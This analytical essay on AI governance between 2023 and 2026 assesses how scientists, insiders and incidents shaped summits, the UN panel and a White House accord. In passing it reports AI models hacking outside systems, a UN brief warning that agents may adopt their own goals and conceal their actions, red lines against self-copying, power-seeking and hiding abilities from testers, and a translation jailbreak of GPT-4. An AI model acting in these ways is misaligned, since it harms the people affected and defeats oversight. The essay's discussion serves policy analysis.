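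Britain also had other reasons to hold a summit. TRT World's *UK to host world's first AI summit* notes that the G7 had called for action on AI in May, and that Britain hoped to host a global AI regulator after leaving the EU. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the preparations, wrote that British leadership on safety was already attracting "cutting-edge talent and investment".

These reasons better explain why Britain wanted an AI summit than why it chose the subject it did. According to NDTV's *Governments Should Listen* (2026), Sunak recalled in September 2026 that he had put loss of control on the Bletchley agenda and had "worried it sounded like science fiction". A prime minister who cared only about investment would have had little reason to risk looking foolish. His recollection is fairly good evidence that warnings changed what governments discussed in 2023, but it doesn't show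 whose warnings did. Sunak also now advises Anthropic, whose chief executive was at the May meeting.

The people who gave the warnings got less of what they asked for. Six months after the pause letter, its organiser, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British process as a way to slow AI down (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). Just before the summit, Bengio and other experts asked governments to start work on a treaty. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists the proposed treaty's main parts as limits on the computing power used to train a system, a commission to check compliance, and a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

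Governments at Bletchley took up the problem the scientists had raised but agreed to none of these remedies. According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, they did agree on an international advisory panel and a report on the state of the science. Bengio, one of the scientists' best-known spokesmen, would chair the report with a British secretariat.

### The *Science* paper and two sets of rules

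The paper in *Science*, whose lead author was Bengio, was much more specific than the letters of 2023. Its 25 authors included Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the economist Daniel Kahneman. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises what they wanted from governments:

- Expert oversight bodies with far more money. The American agency that regulates food and drugs had $6.7 billion a year, 670 times the budget of the country's AI Safety Institute.
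- Compulsory risk assessments with enforceable consequences.
- A duty on companies to demonstrate that their systems cannot cause harm.
- Strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.
- Readiness to license the most capable future systems, and to halt their development if necessary.

At the Seoul summit, which began the next day, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for holding back dangerous models. These frameworks resemble the automatic requirements in the paper, but governments could have taken the idea from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published similar ones in 2023. The promise was also voluntary, and the paper had argued that voluntary measures were not enough.

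Governments' interest had also affected what the experts wrote. When an early version of the paper came out in October 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote it, told TIME that governments were asking AI researchers, "What is to be done?" If the paper did influence governments, that may be partly because they had already asked what to do.

The evidence of academic influence is clearer in the EU and California. The AI Act called for a code of practice explaining how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which finished in July 2025. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce large-scale risks. The experts helped write the text companies now follow, but politicians had already decided that there would be binding duties and a code.

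Changes to a California bill are evidence that scholars' advice influenced the state's AI law. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group led by three scholars for advice on regulating frontier AI. A new bill introduced in early 2025 protected employees who raised concerns, but did not require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In its final report in June, the group recommended more openness from developers and a system for reporting incidents. In July the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added transparency and incident-reporting requirements, and the final law refers to the group's work.

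The companies' opposition to SB 1047 also affected the result, because Newsom wanted something they could accept. And he had asked the academics for help, which made their task easier than persuading a governor who had not. One of the three, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since become a senior executive at Anthropic. Even so, his group changed a law that binds the largest American AI developers, which few open letters have done.

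### The International AI Safety Report

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley was supposed to give them a shared account of the evidence. Scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, contributed to an interim version, which appeared in May 2024. Chatham House noted that it was open about uncertainty and stressed how hard it is to test general-purpose AI thoroughly. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, where it received little attention.

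The second full edition came out in February 2026, before the Delhi summit. More than 100 experts worked on it, and about 30 governments and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, nominated people to an advisory panel. The United States had supported the earlier editions but did not back this one, probably because American officials objected more to the whole exercise than to any particular finding.

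Because the report makes no recommendations, it can influence policy only when other people use its evidence. Participants at a conference hosted by Singapore's government in April 2025 based a list of safety research priorities on it, and the California group cited it in its advice to Newsom. A citation is weak evidence of influence, because advisers may cite a report that only confirms what they already thought. Still, people who want to weaken a law can no longer easily dismiss the risks as the opinion of a few campaigners.

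### Red lines and a call to stop

Chinese and Western scientists have also made joint recommendations through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, the red lines they proposed in Beijing included that AI systems should not copy themselves without human approval, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities from testers. The signatories included Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

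American and Chinese officials held talks in Geneva two months after the Beijing meeting, but Biden and Xi had agreed to those talks the previous November. In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. Two years later, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is consistent with that advice. But diplomats did not need AI researchers to suggest such a channel, because the United States and the Soviet Union had set up an emergency hotline in 1963. The attack on Hugging Face had also given them a recent reason to create one.

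The dialogues may have had more influence through the people who attended than through their statements. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, who also co-wrote the *Science* paper, chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI. Outsiders will probably never know whether he passes on what he hears from foreign colleagues, a difficulty that also arose with the Pugwash meetings.

Two public appeals in autumn 2025 were more ambitious. In September, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel Prize winners, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI and have them in force, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not say what the red lines should be. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center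 for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories to the statement.

By early December 2026, neither appeal had got what it asked for. The United States and China had not agreed to any enforceable red lines, and neither had banned work on superintelligence. Two months after the superintelligence statement, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described the long series of appeals as "experts screaming into the void". That fairly describes the results in Washington, but both appeals asked for a great deal. A ban on superintelligence would have required the leading countries to give up what they were competing for, and an open letter was unlikely to persuade them while the worst dangers were still predictions.

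### "Pacing the Frontier"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies in an open letter to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent criticism. The Hill reported that six of them did not give their names. California's law has since protected some employees who raise concerns, though its sponsor had wanted such protection anyway.

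The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and more than 1,300 soon afterwards. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter.

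This caution made the letter easier to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought it said as much as it could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that it played down the danger. Most employees still did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and cover all kinds of jobs, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

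Other companies were telling the US government the opposite. In the same week, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and 48 other firms formed an alliance to promote AI models that anyone can download, Information Age reported. AI development would be harder to slow down if such models were widespread.

The letter's main request got only a partial response. Trump rejected a slowdown, but the testing methods Bessent expected to exchange with China are among the tools a slowdown would require. The attack on Hugging Face, two weeks before the letter came out, could also explain the interest in these methods. Some signatories had good access to officials, including Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's 2025 plan for AI before he joined OpenAI. But no American official has said publicly that the letter changed their mind.

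The letter had a more visible effect abroad. On 21 September, the president of the European Commission and the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Some of its wording is very close to that of the employees' letter.

| | "Pacing the Frontier", July | Leaders' statement, September |
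|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "To realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large may need" more time | "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now" |
| What for | To "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | To "address these risks and strengthen oversight" |
| The danger | Progress that "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" AI | Progress that "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" |
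| The main request | American support for tools to slow AI research | Compulsory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution |

Any one of these phrases could be a coincidence, but together they suggest that whoever drafted the leaders' statement had read the letter or something based on it. The leaders left out the idea of buying time, however, which was the point of the letter. Their request for evaluators with enough access to assess risks is closer to Amodei's September essay, as CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* observed. The statement mentions recent incidents first, and then warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

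### The UN in September 2026

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the leaders' statement, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The countries most involved in frontier AI were largely missing from the signatories, as the rivalry explanation predicts. Rivalry may explain more than the scientists' arguments do. Germany, for example, opposed binding duties on developers in 2023 but called for compulsory testing in 2026. In between, its leading AI company, Aleph Alpha, had given up competing to build the most capable general models. France, which did not sign, still had Mistral to protect.

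The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own warning on the day of the leaders' statement. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, after a UN advisory group that included several academics recommended one. Its 40 members come from all regions. Governments chose them from a list drawn up by the secretary-general, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

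The panel's first report, in July, found that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. It warned that safeguards might come too late if governments waited for complete evidence, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A full assessment is due in 2027.

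In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) questioned whether readers could trust the report. The panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and a private foundation), but it had not disclosed how much they gave or published its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues did not claim that anyone had captured the panel. They also objected that the report played down disagreements and relied heavily on evidence from AI companies, despite warning readers about such evidence.

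The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was about the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers had long said that loss of control would require a system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. The brief said that all three had come together that summer. It warned that training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they did, but it did not predict a more serious loss of control.

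The leaders cannot have been responding to a brief that came out on the same day, unless they had seen it in advance. They may have been influenced by the July report, which said similar things, or by the incident itself. For most governments, the panel's main value may be that it gives them an explanation that doesn't come from American companies or the American government. They still have few ways to act on its findings. The panel calculated that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15%, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act before it's too late*.

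In the same week, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his last address to the assembled leaders. Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts in *Statement* (2026). Guterres's wording is another sign that company insiders had changed the vocabulary. A year earlier, campaigners and politicians had mostly talked about pausing or stopping AI.

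### The letter of 13 October

Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the scientists also wanted companies to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They said voluntary commitments were not enough.

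The scientists called some of the recent incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They did not present the incidents as proof that AI was uncontrollable. LeCun, who did not sign, similarly saw the incidents as engineering failures. Better containment matters whichever side is right, so by asking for it the scientists could appeal to people who disagreed about the larger danger.

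However, governments had already started on much of what the scientists proposed. The American Super Intelligence Force had told companies to report incidents four days before the scientists' letter. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" to handle testing and incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. If Canada gets its board, people who remember only the letter may credit the scientists with Solomon's idea. But Solomon may have got the idea from scientists himself, and nearly 70 of those who signed the letter were from Canada.

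The EU was not persuaded that it needed anything new. A few days before the letter, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The body the scientists wanted did not exist by the end of November, but seven weeks is very little time to create an international organisation.

### Academics, insiders and incidents

The incidents of 2026 probably did more than any letter to make governments act when they did. Trump revoked the main American reporting rule eight months after the *Science* paper, but his administration demanded incident reports within days of Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. Between those two decisions, the scientists' arguments had changed much less than the evidence available to officials.

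But officials who suddenly wanted to act after an incident still needed a policy. Scientists had been recommending outside testing and incident reports for years, so officials had proposals to choose from, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict. They could also have found these ideas elsewhere. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already rely on incident reporting and independent scrutiny. The *Science* paper had also borrowed from aviation.

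Whether governments act seems to depend more on how much they would have to give up than on who is asking. Academics and insiders have both had some success when they asked for reports, tests or new expert bodies, but neither group has persuaded governments to limit the pace of AI, and incidents have not led governments to do so either.

Company insiders have had better access to governments than academics have. Three chief executives discussed existential threats with Sunak before the extinction statement appeared, and two of them briefed the Security Council three years later. Insiders also know more about unreleased systems, but governments have reason to doubt their motives. The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) reports suspicions that some executives want to protect their lead, and also to prevent a government backlash or spend less. Academics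 can help by confirming or rejecting what executives claim. Both groups said similar things in public in 2023 and 2026, which probably made each more persuasive but makes it hard to separate their influence.

The best recent testimony from a head of government concerns scientists at the AI Security Institute, who belong to neither group. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs, three days after a cyberattack disrupted Britain's benefits ministry. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he read out a letter from the institute. It said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

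Burnham also blamed AI tools for the cyberattack, but the attack does not easily explain his worry about AI that builds better AI. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency had found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. Somebody had to tell Burnham about the danger of AI that improves itself. The institute was not his only source, since he had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, two days earlier, but he chose to read the institute's words to MPs.

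He also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister in the Cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The attack probably made these proposals more urgent, but he had already chosen AI as the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency.

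If the 2023 warnings helped persuade Sunak to set up the institute, they were still having an effect three years and two prime ministers later. The people who signed the pause letter wanted AI development to stop for six months. They may instead have helped give the British government its own scientists, who could write to the prime minister when most politicians had stopped listening to open letters.

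## What happens to safety concerns when their advocates are not invited

The British institute's scientists could write to Burnham because they already worked for his government. Most people who worry about AI have no such channel, so they want to join the meetings where officials and executives decide what to do. Safety researchers and human rights groups have complained since 2023 that the hosts left them out or ignored them. It is easier to find out who was absent than whether their absence did harm, because a government that doesn't care about a problem is also unlikely to invite the people who do.

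### How absence could matter

When safety advocates are not involved in planning a meeting, nobody may propose safety as a topic. Officials planning a summit on AI and growth could fill two days with data centres, skills and investment without ever deciding to leave safety out. An advocate who helped plan the agenda would at least make them decide whether to include it.

The absence of safety advocates can also affect the wording of an agreement. Changing "will" to "should" can turn a duty into advice, and people who want the duty are the most likely to notice. But they may lose the argument even when present. The 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines asked one member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to help draw up "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He complained in 2019 that members from industry had insisted on removing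 the phrase. The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead.

Officials who meet only one side hear only that side's facts. Forlini (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. The companies could therefore object to any test that was impractical or unfair to them, but independent researchers had no chance to point out any that were too easy.

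Promises can also lapse when the people who asked for them are not invited, because they usually remember when a promise is due and those who made it may prefer not to raise it.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government invited more than 40 universities and civil society organisations to Bletchley Park, along with ministers from 28 countries and the leading AI companies. Bengio and Russell attended, along with the two groups behind the pause letter and the extinction statement. The AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which study harms that AI already causes, also attended.

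Most rights groups and trade unions were not invited. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it excluded the workers and communities AI was most likely to harm, and that it focused on remote risks.

The agenda largely supports their complaint. On the first day, misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control each had a separate discussion, while elections, bias, crime and global inequality shared one.

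The declaration that governments signed still included the rights groups' concerns, listing fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias among the issues to address. The new AI Safety Institute also planned to test for bias. A new British government dropped that work 15 months later, and could easily have done so even if every group that signed the letter had been at the summit.

Governments had negotiated the declaration in advance and published it on the first day, so the guests had little chance to change it. The scientists had more influence over the follow-up, mainly through the report that Bengio chaired. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. Governments promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals to discuss before Paris.

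### Paris, February 2025

France invited far more people to its summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the format to the UN's climate conferences. The summit brought together 100 countries, followed four days of scientific and cultural events, and had side events for almost every interest.

However, the summit did much less about safety. The organisers gave the scientists' report a side event, and the programme had no session on what the companies had done since Seoul. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", and banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

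The best evidence that attendance made little difference is a draft of the summit's statement dated 30 January, eleven days before the opening. Transformer's *Leaked* published the whole text. In the draft, governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they do not mention the thresholds they had promised to work out. They promise to keep addressing only one specific risk, the risk to "information integrity", which is part of AI safety in the broad sense.

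Experts attacked the draft before the summit began. Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The same article describes the final statement as identical to the draft, so governments had settled what they would say about AI policy before the guests in Paris debated it.

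The long guest list also did little for people who work on present harms. The statement mentions human rights, gender equality and consumer protection, but on energy and jobs it mostly promises "observatories" to collect information. The energy observatory matched recommendations that a non-profit, The Future Society, had received in a consultation before the summit. If the consultation influenced the statement, it was because participants gave their views before most guests had arrived.

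These accounts of Paris come from people who wanted a summit about safety. The two researchers who wrote the RUSI commentary work for a French organisation that promotes AI risk management, and Transformer's main funder also funds AI safety research. A French official could reply that Bletchley had neglected energy, jobs and poorer countries, and that Paris needed to address them. The leaked draft is still strong evidence, because anyone can read it and check what it omits.

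Companies kept their promises from Seoul better than the summit's programme would suggest. About ten of the sixteen had published a framework, or at least a draft, by the end of the summit, several of them in its final days or the week before. The deadline seems to have prompted most companies to publish even though nobody in Paris enforced it. A session on the frameworks would have been awkward because Mistral, which the hosts were promoting, was among the companies that had published nothing.

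The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Vance had played down safety in his speech, but the British government complained that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The RUSI commentary interprets this as a sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public disagreement with Washington.

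### New Delhi, February 2026

The next summit was the first in a developing country and by far the largest, with hundreds of thousands of visitors to its exhibition. Researchers who warn about catastrophe, including Russell, attended. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of its seven themes. Most of the others concerned access to AI, skills, economic growth and the use of AI for social good.

More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, and it is easier to get that many signatures when signatories commit to little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

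A wider guest list may still have improved one safety measure. In New Delhi, several leading companies promised to improve how they test AI systems in different languages. This matters for safety because safeguards can be weaker in some languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 with 79% of their harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. English-speaking safety researchers meeting alone might have overlooked this weakness or considered it minor, but an Indian host had an obvious reason to care about it.

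The companies also promised to share data on how people use AI. Neither promise deals with loss of control or obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model. Switzerland agreed to host the next summit in 2027.

### The White House, 29 September 2026

No university scientist or civil society group appears on the guest list for Trump's AI lunch, which Axios obtained and described in Isenstadt and Curi's *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (2026). Besides Trump and his co-host, House speaker Mike Johnson, the article identifies 19 people from companies or investment firms and ten officials. The list dates from before the event, and the Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear* describes a table with 34 places, so a few people may be missing from the list, though there is no sign that any of them came from a university or a campaign.

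That same day, Hinton and Bengio were among researchers warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI accelerates its own development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*). They were not at the lunch, but Amodei was. He had published his call for a slowdown 17 days earlier and had dinner with Trump two days earlier. The Straits Times reports that he sat far from the president, while Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sat on either side of Trump.

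The lunch produced a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it the week before at a state dinner for Xi, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He sat next to Johnson there, and they discussed AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang, who helped recruit other companies. Before the lunch, Zuckerberg sent executives a draft. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

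An academic who had got into the lunch could have done little about the text by then, because the companies it was supposed to restrain had already agreed on it.

### What the companies signed

The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits". A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check this too, and a committee of independent directors to oversee it all. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, monitor models' "alignment" (whether they behave as their developers intend), and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

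The document includes a surprising amount about safety, given that no independent researcher seems to have helped write it. Six companies have now endorsed the outside evaluation that researchers had long wanted. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains the line about hacking better than the guest list does. Safety in the narrow sense also had supporters inside the companies, but nobody at the lunch had the job of representing people who suffer from biased decisions or lose their privacy. None of the four layers covers those harms, limits the pace of development, or requires companies to publish what their auditors find.

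The accord's wording is also weak. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examined it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the companies only "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former official argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they agree to meet regularly to set standards.

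That criticism is slightly too harsh, since the companies also say they "are committed to doing this". But the accord set no deadline, so a company that had done nothing after a year could still have said it was committed.

The outside auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so inadequate controls could pass. For example, if a company checks one in every thousand of its agents' actions for signs of hacking, an auditor could confirm that rate and approve, without asking whether it is enough. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document also names no auditors, sets no technical standards for them and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance.

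Companies can choose their own auditors, and will presumably pay them. Financial auditing shows the risk. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and another $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a body to inspect the auditors themselves. The accord has a committee of independent directors but no body to inspect auditors. California may partly fill the gap through laws it passed in October that set up a way to validate AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

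The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is much more favourable. Cato likes the freedom to choose an auditor because government licensing has its own risks. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could punish companies that break their public promises. This is plausible, but the FTC would find it easier to prove that a company had missed a deadline than that it had stopped believing something.

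### What has happened under the accord

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the lunch. He told it to engage with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The list does not include universities, though rights groups could reasonably claim to count as public interest groups.

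The force held its first meeting on 15 October and set up a working group on the accord under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The force discussed no new rules, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), which counts the 120 days from that meeting. That would make the deadline 12 February, not 1 February.

The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biological dangers and control of models. Clayton said David Sacks would lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks had been a guest at the lunch. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the accord as "mission accomplished". Amodei had called it only "a start".

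Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and finally agreed on some dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

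The dates address part of the complaint about wording. On 1 January anyone can ask whether OpenAI has hired an auditor for this purpose, and a refusal to answer would also be informative. In its first two months, however, the accord produced a working group and a timetable but no published audit.

In the White House statement about the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but both have reasons to want the public to stay calm, so an independent cryptographer's opinion would have been more credible.

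### Attendance and influence

Independent researchers attended the Paris meeting, yet it arguably did less for safety than a lunch that included none, which suggests that attendance did not determine the outcome. The table compares who attended each meeting with who controlled its text.

| Meeting | Independent safety researchers | Who controlled the text | Main result for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
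| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Many, in the main discussions | Governments, before the summit | Catastrophic risk as the main subject, and a scientific report |
| Paris, 2025 | Many, mostly at side events | Governments, at least eleven days before | Praise for earlier summits |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Some | Governments | Voluntary promises on testing languages and sharing data on use |
| White House, 2026 | Apparently none | Company executives, in the preceding days | A voluntary promise of controls and outside auditors |

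Who was invited seems to have mattered less than what the hosts wanted and who saw the summit text before it was final. Sunak wanted a summit about frontier risks, and scientists helped him hold it. Macron wanted investment and a larger role for France, so scientists with the same message were given a side room. An advocate with limited time may therefore achieve more by finding out who is writing the first draft than by asking for an invitation.

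Attending a meeting can still be valuable later, because an attendee may meet the official who drafts the next statement. A scientist in the room can also correct a false claim before a minister repeats it in public, and no document would record the correction.

### China and the poorer countries

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some British politicians, and China signed the declaration. But it was not among the smaller group of countries that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models. China is not in the G7, and it did not join the international network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Some caution about including China is justified, because tests of hacking or weapons ability can reveal secrets. But its exclusion also means that Chinese scientists had little part in developing shared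 methods for detecting loss of control, an area where better tests would benefit both Britain and China.

Poorer countries have been absent far more often. In 2024, a UN advisory group found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The New Delhi summit and the UN's scientific panel have since given more of them a place. These countries can put problems such as language on the agenda, but they have few ways to make an American or Chinese company solve them.

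### Gains made outside the room

People whom governments leave out of a meeting can try somewhere else. Five weeks after the Bletchley summit, EU negotiators agreed to ban some discriminatory uses of AI, as many rights groups had campaigned for them to do. That ban is worth more than a place at a summit that passed no laws, though the groups did not get everything they wanted and police can still use live facial recognition in some cases.

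American critics of AI companies can also pursue their concerns through other channels. State laws cover transparency and incident reports, and Illinois now requires safety audits, which the accord only promises. Private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees are investigating alleged harms more aggressively, according to Crowell & Moring, which also describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent evaluation. Before the lunch, Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, said it would be "an utter failure" without real guardrails. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had appeared on the same stage that month to call for a rethink of the AI race, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

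The press may have been even more useful. Basu recounts that on the day of the lunch, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who gave those warnings had far better access than any academic, but they achieved little until a newspaper reported them. Private talks between scientists, such as the meetings in Beijing and Venice, have also continued whether or not governments were interested.

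But opponents of safety measures can use the same routes. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies under competition law for allegedly coordinating to slow development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Congress could also override state laws. Newspapers and American courts can do little about a dangerous system in a Chinese laboratory, so some problems require a place where governments negotiate.

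### What a seat can cost

Invitations often come with conditions, such as the ban on recommendations in Bengio's report. That condition was probably worth accepting for Bengio, because he could still sign letters and make recommendations under his own name. Government scientists usually don't have that freedom.

Other groups have decided that taking part was not worthwhile. In October 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and civil society. It said it had seen no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour. Staying would have given the companies credibility without gaining Access Now much in return.

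Amodei faced a similar choice at the White House. By signing, he helped commit five other companies to outside checks and kept his access to Trump. But his signature also made it easier for Sacks to present the matter as settled, because the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown had accepted self-regulation. If Amodei had refused, the accord would have looked less impressive, and Anthropic might have had even less influence over the standards the companies are now writing.

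The new auditors will face the same difficulty more directly. An academic institute that audits a frontier company will see things that other researchers cannot. But if it depends on that company for fees and continued access, it may hesitate to publish a damaging conclusion. A right to publish and long contracts that the company cannot cancel would reduce this risk.

### A fair test of exclusion

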